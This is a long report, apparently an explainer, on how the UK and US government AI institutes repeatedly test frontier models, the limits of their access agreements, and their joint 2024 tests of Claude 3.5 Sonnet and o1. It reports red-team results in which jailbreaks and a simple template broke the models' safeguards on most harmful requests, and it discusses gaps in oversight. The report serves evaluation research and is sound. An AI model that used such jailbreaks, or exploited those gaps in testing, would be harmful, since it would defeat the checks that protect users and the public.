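# Repeated government testing of frontier AI models as a fixed point of comparison

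## What are the government AI institutes, and why would repeated testing matter?

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), are government bodies that test the most capable AI models, often before release. Both date from November 2023. They have since tested successive generations of models from the same few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and have published some of their findings. The result is a series of measurements by testers who do not sell the models. Unlike a single test, such a series might let people notice a change so gradual that they would otherwise get used to it.

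### Where the institutes came from

The UK institute grew out of a smaller government team, called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In June 2023 the science and technology department had one AI researcher (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*, 2024). The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to the technology secretary's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). He launched it a week later at an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as Britain's contribution to a collaboration on safety testing that governments and AI companies agreed at the summit.

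The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute the mission of keeping sudden, unforeseen progress in AI from catching Britain, or humanity as a whole, by surprise. In outline, the department argued for a state body on three grounds. Developers tested their own models, but to no common standard of quality or consistency. Most of that testing took place inside the largest companies, where nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have. Minimising surprise is an odd goal, though, because people also stop being surprised by things they have slowly got used to. An institute that judged itself by how seldom it surprised ministers could therefore succeed for the wrong reason.

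The UK institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the new name reflected "a clearer, more focused remit". In July 2026 the government moved the institute from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*).

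President Biden's executive order on AI led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its original aims were to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of outside organisations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presents this as a change of purpose as well as name. The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also assess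 foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

The institute received its third name in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump directed federal agencies that September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the new name follows that usage. Little else changed on paper. The list of tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 renaming therefore deserves more attention than the 2026 one from anyone following results across the years, because it came with a new remit, which can end one line of testing and start another.

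Neither institute approves or bans models. The UK institute is not a regulator, and under its founding paper it has no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify systems as "safe". A few months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described its role as "a secondary check". The US institute makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs evaluations and helps industry write voluntary standards, and NIST lists no power to license or stop a model. When the US government did restrict a developer in June 2026, the Commerce Department, rather than the institute, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Any effect the institutes have therefore depends on other people reading the results and deciding whether to act.

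### A single test and a series of tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in existence at the time of testing. The models that qualify change as the field advances, and one that qualified in 2023 would be weak compared with the models of 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains how the UK institute chose what to test in its first year. The institute looked for systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, partly by considering how much computing power went into training them. It acknowledged that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

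An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. (Safeguards are the measures that should stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals and monitoring.) The UK institute uses several kinds, and they differ a great deal in cost:

- In an automated evaluation, the model answers a set of questions or works through set tasks. For open-ended questions a second AI model grades the answers against a rubric that experts wrote, and the institute calibrates those grades against the marks of human experts.
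- In an agent evaluation, testers surround the model with software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. A common format hides a "flag", a piece of text, somewhere in a computer system, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag.
- In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with the model and try to get dangerous help out of it or to break its safeguards.
- In a human uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model and others with existing tools such as internet search. The difference between the groups is the uplift.

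The automated tests take days, and the most intensive work takes weeks. The institute warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because they don't mirror how people use a model in practice. This limits what any long series of tests can show, since the automated tests are also the easiest to repeat on every new model.

One evaluation of one model gives what the AI Security Institute calls a "snapshot". A longitudinal series is a set of evaluations in which successive models take the same tests, or tests similar enough to compare their scores. A longitudinal study in medicine follows the same patients for years, but here the model changes each time, so the test has to stay the same.

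In a small early example from before the Bletchley summit, researchers at the UK's AI Safety Institute analysed how a set of language models had performed on 101 microbiology questions between 2021 and 2023. The institute reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The 60% is hard to interpret alone, since the questions may have been easy, but comparing it with the earlier figure shows how quickly the models improved, which is why the institute published it. The result is still weak evidence about danger, because knowing microbiology is far from being able to make a pathogen, and the institute didn't name the models behind the two percentages.

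To interpret a model's scores, the UK institute compares them with those of people (experts or novices, depending on the risk) and of other state-of-the-art models. Both comparisons are sensible, but the score of a group of human experts on a fixed set of tasks stays the same, while the best other model changes every few months. A model that keeps pace with its rivals will look unremarkable beside them even if all their scores have doubled.

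According to Beaumont, the UK institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, and it used two years of that testing for its first public report on trends.

### Two ways of getting used to things

The worry behind the interest in repeated testing comes from two older pieces of work, neither of them about AI.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the shifting baseline in a one-page 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists measures losses against the stocks and mix of species that existed when its members began their careers. Stocks have shrunk further by the time the next generation starts work, and those smaller stocks become its baseline. Even if every scientist measures accurately, stocks can collapse over several careers without anyone recording the full decline. Pauly proposed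 recovering old observations and treating them as data, including anecdotes such as a 1920s fisherman's complaint about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets.

In AI, the generations are much shorter. An official might start work in 2023, when models answer 60% of those microbiology questions correctly. If the next model scores 68%, the official sees a gain of eight points, which sounds like ordinary progress. A colleague who knows the 2021 figure sees a gain of 63 points.

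Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a known flaw. Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly saw the shuttle depart from its design in ways that might be dangerous, officially acknowledged the problem, reviewed the evidence, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, the departure came to count as normal, which made a slightly larger one easier to accept. She also found that people did this while following the rules and without hiding anything from one another. The standard loosened through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable to the people making them.

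Safeguards offer an AI illustration. In its work before the Bletchley summit, the UK institute found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting, as the AI Safety Institute reported. In April 2024 it tested a group of publicly available models and again found their safeguards vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals. Now imagine a company whose rule is that its model must never help with a weapon. Testers break the rule in an afternoon. No attack follows, the company adds some monitoring and releases the model, and its next rule asks only that a jailbreak should take a skilled person several hours. Two releases later, a result that would have stopped the first one is an ordinary line in a document that nobody finds alarming. (The company is invented; the 2024 findings are about models and don't show how any developer reasoned.)

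Shifting baselines and normalization of deviance are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. When a baseline shifts, people don't know what the earlier state was. Normalization of deviance can happen even to people who know the earlier state and have the records, if they have convinced themselves that the records mean something different.

### What the claim needs in order to hold

This report examines the claim that a stable evaluator that keeps using the same measures can show how much models have changed over time, when everyone else compares each model only with the last one. If ten successive models each gain five points on a dangerous-capability test, each gain looks modest when it is announced, and only someone with the whole series sees the fifty-point rise. The same applies to results that get worse in other ways, such as safeguards that fail more often or models that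 more often act outside their instructions.

Repeated testing works only if the institutes keep getting access to new models, and that access depends on voluntary agreements. Even a few missing models can distort the comparison, because developers have the least reason to hand over a model that will do badly. The missing results may well be the ones that would have shown the largest change.

The measures must also stay comparable, which is harder than keeping the same questions. Scores depend on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or extra training. The AI Security Institute considers it an open question how much elicitation each model should get and how that choice affects comparisons between systems. If testers get better at elicitation between one model and the next, their improvement accounts for some of the rise in scores.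 Tests also become less reliable with use. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with the US institute, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions.

There also has to be a public record, but the best protection against overfitting is to keep a test secret. The UK institute said in 2024 that it kept details of its methods confidential for a similar reason, to prevent manipulation, and that it would publish "a select portion" of its results. A confidential series can still steady the judgement of the ministers and officials who see it, but everyone else must either trust the institute's summary or rely on the developers' own announcements. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press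 contrasts the US institute, which has stopped publishing its research, with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards.

Access, comparability and publication together would do much to solve Pauly's problem, because they would make the old observations available. They would not solve Vaughan's, which requires someone to decide in advance what counts as too much and to keep to that limit when a model crosses it. Under the UK institute's early pilot scheme, the institute ran quick automated tests first, then did more intensive work if they suggested a relevant rise in capability "compared to previous SOTA" (state of the art). This is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but a long run of small rises might never trigger the intensive work, because each model is compared only with the previous best. The document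 describing the scheme also sets out a plan for capability thresholds, under which the institute would decide beforehand which results are high enough that they should trigger action to reduce the risk.

Someone who set a safety threshold in 2024, knowing little about how people would use these models, may have good reason to change it in 2026. But good reasons and convenient ones are hard to tell apart for the people making the change, particularly in the week when a model has just crossed the threshold. A fair check is whether the reason would have persuaded anyone before the result came in. Outsiders can apply that check only if the old threshold, the new threshold and the date of the change are all on the record.

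## What do the access agreements give the institutes?

Government testers, like anyone else, can download a released open model or use a closed one as a customer. They need the developer's help to test a model before its release or with its safeguards switched off, and neither institute can compel that help. The agreements that provide this help have become more detailed since 2023, but the public knows about them mostly from short announcements.

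### From Bletchley to the first memoranda

The first commitment came from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The summit's chair published this as a statement of outcomes. It named no models and set no dates, so a company could fall short of its intent without breaking any specific term.

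Disputes began within months of the Bletchley summit. Press reports in early 2024 described companies releasing new models without first giving the UK institute access. The companies reasonably wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a problem, since nobody had settled either question at the summit.

The British and American governments signed a memorandum with each other on 1 April 2024. They agreed to align their methods, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. No developer signed it, so it didn't give either institute any new access.

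The US institute announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. (This is the date on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, though some later accounts give September 2025.) Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. The institute would have access to "major new models" before and after their release and would work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks. It also planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

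NIST did not define "major", which could leave gaps in a series of tests. Developers update their models often, and if a company regards each of five updates as minor, the institute may see the model only before the first and after the last.

### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* is more specific than the 2024 announcement. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, as well as joint research. They also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can draw on secret knowledge about weapons or cyber attacks. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national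 security.

NIST added that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to, and someone who breaks its safeguards will get the answer. But a model without safeguards can't show how well the safeguards work, so a full assessment needs both versions. "Frequently" also implies that developers don't always supply such models. If testers get one model without safeguards and its successor with them, the dangerous-capability score could fall even though the newer model is more capable, so anyone comparing the two needs to know which version of each the testers had.

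By that date the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models in the announcement.

The terms of the older agreements had also changed by then. NIST wrote that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, and MeriTalk identified these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not describe the changes, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the 2024 plan to give feedback alongside the UK institute survived. Agreement pages have since been removed from the US website, which leaves less information public.

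The British agreements vary in scope. The UK government signed broad memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, which covered AI in public services and the economy as well as security. The UK institute's own memorandum with Google DeepMind, announced in December 2025, is mainly about research and provides for joint publications and shared access to the company's models, data and ideas. The institute also has an agreement with Microsoft. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* attributes the institute's access to models before deployment to "voluntary agreements with major AI developers". The institute referred to "long-standing arrangements" for testing in a September 2026 letter that appears in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

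Britain's access also depends on the US government, which has signed none of these agreements with developers. The United States reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. In October 2026, after that reported request, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. When reporters asked how durable this access was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

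The table gives the main terms that the parties have announced.

| Developer | Institute | Date announced | Stated terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers at Bletchley | UK institute and other governments | November 2023 | Government involvement in testing before and after release |
| OpenAI | US institute | 29 August 2024; since renegotiated | Major new models before and after release; joint research; feedback on safety |
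| Anthropic | US institute | 29 August 2024; since renegotiated | Same as OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | UK institute | December 2025 | Shared access to models, data and ideas for research; joint publications |
| Google DeepMind | US institute | 5 May 2026 | Evaluation before release; assessment afterwards; research; support for classified testing |
| Microsoft | US institute | 5 May 2026 | Same as Google DeepMind's US agreement |
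| xAI | US institute | 5 May 2026 | Same as Google DeepMind's US agreement |

### What developers still decide

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not include all frontier companies. The 2024 and 2026 announcements together cover five companies, but not Meta, which also develops frontier models. None of the announced terms requires a company that has signed to submit every model. An outsider who finds a gap in the series can't tell whether the developer withheld the model, the institute was too busy to test it, or the model was tested but nobody published the result.

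The agreements don't guarantee testing time either. A developer that hands over a model four days before launch leaves no time for the slower tests. If an institute found a serious weakness in its third week of testing the previous model, finding nothing in four days with the new one would be poor evidence that the weakness was gone.

The institutes act as advisers and have no veto over release. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the US agreements support. A developer that receives a bad result can still release the model unchanged and on schedule.

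The announced terms also do not give the institutes a right to publish what they find. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. NIST has not said in its announcements whether a developer may review a report, ask for cuts or block it. This is probably the most damaging omission for anyone who wants to use the results as a public reference point. When testing is classified, secrecy rules may prevent publication even if the developer does not object.

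### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It created a second route to early access, for cyber security only, and gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency.

Under the order, officials first develop a classified way to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model reaches the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for this decision while the model is in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government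 choose together. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure.

In the order, the period of "up to" 30 days comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, and the wording sets a maximum but no minimum. Some accounts, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), incorrectly place the period before the public release. The government may therefore see a model earlier than those accounts suggest.

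NIST, the US institute's parent agency, has only a consulting role in this process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, as independent assessors. They would help catch errors, but the public would still not see the threshold or any change to it.

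The order set a 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework to put all this into practice. On 3 August an official said the work was finished by the deadline but did not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, sources told Axios that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would receive the details. The order does not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

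The press has reported a few of the framework's terms. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies may submit closed models for review under agreed security conditions, and the framework does not restrict open models after release. Many of the best Chinese models are open, so this leaves out much of the Chinese frontier. The US institute can still test those models after release, but by then it is too late to find problems early.

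The framework is separate from the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, which concerns the companies' own controls. In December the signatories agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors hired by a company could do useful work, but they add to the government's series of tests only if they run the same tests and share the results.

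### How voluntary is the access?

The order explicitly rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Critics called this licensing by another name, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. OpenAI had already been briefing officials privately on the model when the commerce secretary phoned its chief executive to warn against releasing it without approval, according to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, which cites the technology publication The Information.

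The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The center is an advocacy group opposed to the administration, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. Still, the sequence of events makes it hard to treat a developer's consent as entirely free. The government evidently can delay a release in practice, but it does so through export law and direct pressure, and the agreements give the institutes no part in either.

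This complicates the otherwise good case for voluntary access. Agreements are quick to make and change, and NIST says its own are flexible enough to keep up with AI. They may also encourage candour. A developer that trusts the testers can hand over an early checkpoint (a saved version of an unfinished model), switch off safeguards and explain known weaknesses, whereas one that is merely complying with a statute might supply only what the law requires, as late as it allows. The evaluations of unreleased models and the frequent removal of safeguards suggest that some such cooperation happens, but the evidence comes from NIST, which has an interest in presenting its agreements as a success.

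This kind of candour depends on what developers expect to follow from it. A company has little reason to hide a problem if testing leads to private advice, but more reason to be careful if it might lead to export controls or an embarrassing public report before a launch. Participation has other drawbacks too, and the Congressional Research Service mentions probing questions about a model's design and training data. If a voluntary system also publishes bad results, developers have to keep volunteering for something that can hurt them. Some may do so to protect their reputation or get the government's expertise, but it seems unwise to rely on this for the worst results.

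Supporters of a legal duty usually point to other industries. Sanger (2026) observes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that drug companies can't approve their own medicines and Boeing can't certify its own aircraft. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the Biden administration's voluntary pledge of 2023 and has since consulted for Anthropic, told Sanger that those who wrote the pledge had known pledges alone would not be enough. The Congressional Research Service identifies more specific weaknesses in the 2026 order: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

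The comparison with medicines and aircraft supports a licensing system, but a reliable series of tests doesn't require one. Congress could require developers to submit each model above a stated size or capability, allow a minimum number of weeks for testing, and let the institute publish the main results, without giving anyone the power to block a release. A law that named particular tests would quickly go out of date, so the institute would have to keep choosing them. Developers could still share early checkpoints by agreement. Some might share less once they had a legal minimum to point to, which would be a real drawback. But for comparing models over time, ordinary tests of every model above the threshold are probably more useful than deep access to whichever models developers chose to offer.

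The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go further and create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This would at least replace an improvised power with one whose use outsiders could examine.

A president could not impose compulsory clearance by order alone. Just Security argues that doing so would require an existing statutory power or a new law, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt without one. One bill before Congress in 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The Democrats won both houses in November and have promised more oversight of AI companies, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any effort on AI would take.

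## How did the two institutes test models together, and did they measure the same thing?

The US institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic led to published results within months. The US and UK institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They published a summary and a long technical report on each model. The institutes mostly ran different tests, so their scores can seldom be used to check each other. But they tested several older models in both rounds, and comparing those models' scores across rounds shows how consistent the tests were.

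### From access to report

US AISI and UK AISI tested Sonnet during a "limited period of access" before its release, but their full report doesn't give the length of that period. Staff began with a development set, practice tasks that did not count towards the score. They read the results by hand, looking for problems that might be holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts and test environments. Then they ran the full set of tests and reviewed the results. A few bugs appeared only after the full run, including time-outs in one of the model's tools caused by changes to the UK institute's own systems. The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before Sonnet's release and with OpenAI before o1's, but neither summary mentions any change that a developer made in response.

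The o1 test was less orderly because the early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The testers altered their software to help it recover from errors. Some problems remained after the first full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks before running everything again. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and made no claims about other versions. On one group of UK tasks, in which some of the tools are deliberately faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, while the three older models with published scores succeeded in 60% to 73%. A gap that large may reflect the early version more than the model OpenAI released.

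Many of the tests were agent evaluations. In these, the software around the model (the scaffold) sent it a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a proposed action, which the scaffold ran as a command in an isolated Linux environment. The scaffold then added the result to the next prompt, and the loop continued until the model finished the task or reached its limit. The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For the cyber tasks, they also included a program for taking compiled software apart.

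A model's score depends a lot on how many attempts it gets. On Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from hacking competitions, the US institute gave each model ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It reported both Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, and Pass@10, the share of challenges the model solved at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model solves one challenge in two of its ten attempts and fails a second challenge all ten times. Across the two challenges, its Pass@1 is 10% and its Pass@10 is 50%. Pass@10 suits hacking because an attacker can usually see which attempt worked.

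All the models had the same message limit, but it restricted some more than others. Halving it would have lowered the upgraded Sonnet's Cybench score by less than one percentage point. o1 kept finding new solutions with extra messages after the other models' progress had slowed, so the limit may have hidden more of o1's ability than of theirs. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, and acknowledged that their results may therefore understate what the models could achieve.

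### Separate tests of one model

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' tests as "separate but complementary". The Sonnet test covered biology, cyber security, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 test covered the same areas except safeguards, and the institutes tested a version without some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one.

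In cyber security, the US institute used Cybench, while the UK institute used 47 challenges it had selected, 32 of them private. In software, the US institute asked models to improve machine-learning programs, using a public benchmark called MLAgentBench. The UK institute used a broader set of tasks, such as repairing a broken server or answering questions by browsing the web. Only the US institute published biology results, because the UK institute withheld its own both times.

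The two institutes used different challenges, which covered more ground but makes disagreement hard to interpret. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges in ten attempts, against 35% for the best older model. It solved every challenge that any of the older models solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. But on the UK institute's easiest level, o1 solved 79% of the challenges and the upgraded Sonnet solved 90%. The UK institute concluded that o1 was within the margin of error of the best existing models. Both findings could be right, and the reports don't show whether the institutes would have agreed if they had set the same challenges.

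The safeguard tests on Sonnet come closest to a replication. Both institutes used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests (the UK institute used part of it), but each chose its own attacks. The US institute used variants of public jailbreaks and got the model to comply with most of the requests. The UK institute used an attack it had developed against the earlier Sonnet, which worked on 77.8% of the requests in a single attempt and 97.8% within five. In a separate test of agents, a simple template raised the model's compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%. The two teams reached the same conclusion using different attacks, which is fairly strong evidence that the safeguards were weak.

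The tests are weak evidence about whether the upgraded Sonnet resisted attacks better than the earlier one. The success rate of the UK institute's attack fell from 98.7% on the earlier model to 77.8% on the upgraded one, but this may not reflect an improvement because, as US AISI and UK AISI pointed out, an attack tuned on one model tends to work less well on another. The success rate of a second attack rose from 25.0% to 35.7%, while that of a third fell from 53% to 19% over twenty attempts. Someone who repeated just one of these attacks on every new model could have reported either an improvement or a decline, depending on which attack they chose.

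### What happened when older models took the tests again

A reference model is an earlier or rival model that the institutes put through the same tests as the new one. For the Sonnet test, they used the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They kept all three for the o1 test and added the upgraded Sonnet. The first three were already public, and the institutes used the same dated versions both times, so large changes in their scores must come from chance or from changes in the testing. The comparison is slightly less reliable for the upgraded Sonnet, since the institutes first tested it before its release.

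The table combines the main scores from the joint November and December reports by US AISI and UK AISI. All figures are percentages, and the margins are one standard error. A dash means that the institutes did not test the model or did not publish a figure for it.

| Test | Round | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 | o1-preview | Earlier Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench, Pass@1 | Nov | 26.5 ± 6.6 | – | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 25.3 ± 6.4 | 19.0 ± 5.4 |
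| | Dec | 29.8 ± 6.9 | 34.5 ± 7.1 | 25.8 ± 6.5 | 26.2 ± 6.5 | 21.0 ± 5.8 |
| US: Cybench, Pass@10 | Nov | 32.5 | – | – | – | – |
| | Dec | 35.0 ± 7.6 | 45.0 ± 8.0 | 35.0 ± 7.6 | 32.5 ± 7.6 | 27.5 ± 7.1 |
| US: MLAgentBench, average | Nov | 57.3 ± 7.3 | – | – | 46.2 ± 5.3 | 22.5 ± 6.3 |
| | Dec | 48.6 ± 6.1 | 47.7 ± 4.0 | 48.7 ± 6.9 | 30.0 ± 7.0 | 23.6 ± 5.3 |
| UK: cyber, non-expert level, Pass@10 | Nov | 90 | – | – | 82 | 52 |
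| | Dec | 90 | 79 | – | – | – |
| UK: cyber, apprentice level, Pass@10 | Nov | 36 | – | – | 29 | 0 |
| | Dec | 46 | 36 | – | – | – |
| UK: software engineering, Pass@1 | Nov | 66 | – | – | 64 | 48 |
| | Dec | 67 | 50 | – | – | – |
| UK: general reasoning, Pass@1 | Nov | 47 | – | – | 29 | 35 |
| | Dec | – | 57 | 58 | – | – |
| UK: software and reasoning tasks under an hour, Pass@1 | Dec | 58 ± 8 | 55 ± 7 | 60 ± 8 | 46 ± 7 | – |

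Cybench results were the most consistent between the two rounds. No model's Pass@1 changed by more than about three points, well within the margins of error. Results on individual challenges varied more. On one called "back-to-the-past", the earlier Sonnet went from four successes in ten to ten in ten, and the other three models also improved. All four were unlikely to improve at once by chance, so the challenge or the scaffold had probably changed between the rounds.

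On MLAgentBench, the upgraded Sonnet's score fell by almost nine points between the reports and the earlier Sonnet's by sixteen. The US institute had changed the limits on attempts. In November each model had five attempts per task with 60 messages each, and an attempt could run for up to ten hours. In December it had ten attempts with 100 messages each, but its tools could run for no more than two hours. The two-hour cap may explain the fall, though the institutes don't discuss it. The December averages also match the eight tasks with published scores, although the report's text refers to nine. The missing task accounts for little of the change, since the earlier Sonnet averaged 44% on the other eight in November. The reports show little change for GPT-4o, from 22.5% to 23.6%, but the first figure is probably a mistake, because its nine published task scores from November average about 34%.

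On the December version of the test, o1 scored 48% and the older model, the upgraded Sonnet, scored 49%, so the two were about level. Sonnet had scored 57% in November, and comparing o1 with that score would have made o1 look clearly worse. The December comparison works only because the US institute ran Sonnet again instead of copying its score from the previous report.

The UK institute's cyber scores depend on very few challenges. The upgraded Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 46% at apprentice level (challenges suited to someone with one to three years' experience), but the number of challenges fell from 14 to 13, so the rise matches solving six challenges instead of five. The December report also gives o1's score as 46% in one place and 36% in another. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* uses 36%. That figure fits five challenges out of 14 but no whole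 number out of 13, so o1's apparent ten-point deficit may reflect a single challenge.

In November the UK institute also named four challenges that the upgraded Sonnet had solved and that the earlier Sonnet and GPT-4o had not. By the December round, the earlier Sonnet had been tried again and had solved at least three of the four, so most of the list was not evidence of new abilities. It solved one of them only once in ten attempts, so it could easily have missed that one the first time by chance.

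The margins do not cover all of this. The institutes calculated the standard error from how much a model's scores varied between tasks, divided by roughly the square root of the number of tasks. This estimates how the result might change with a different selection of tasks, but not with a different scaffold, as US AISI and UK AISI noted in December. On 40 Cybench challenges, the margin is already seven or eight points for most models. A real gain of five points between two models would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise, though several such gains in a row would be detectable.

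Comparisons within a single report are also biased. For the Sonnet test, the institutes tuned their scaffolds mainly for the two Sonnets. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a new model's dangerous abilities, but it favours the new model over its rivals. The institutes wrote that their comparisons "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". That warning may be too cautious for models that took the same version of the same test, but the MLAgentBench scores support it for comparisons across the two reports.

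In principle, human scores are a steadier basis for comparison. No model in either round solved a Cybench challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. In biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on practical research with scores from PhD-level experts. With tools, the upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, while o1 did worse. Both models were about as good as the experts at reading tables and worse on laboratory protocols and scientific figures. On planning molecular cloning, o1 matched the experts only when testers took its most frequent answer from 20 tries.

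Even a fixed human score needs some interpretation, because the experts could decline to answer while the models had to choose. The US institute therefore credited the experts with the odds of a random guess on questions they skipped. In the o1 round, it also rewrote some sequence questions so that models had to supply the answer instead of choosing one, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's mistakes were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379. A claim that a model has reached expert level may therefore depend partly on whether the questions were multiple choice.

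### Three institutes test one model

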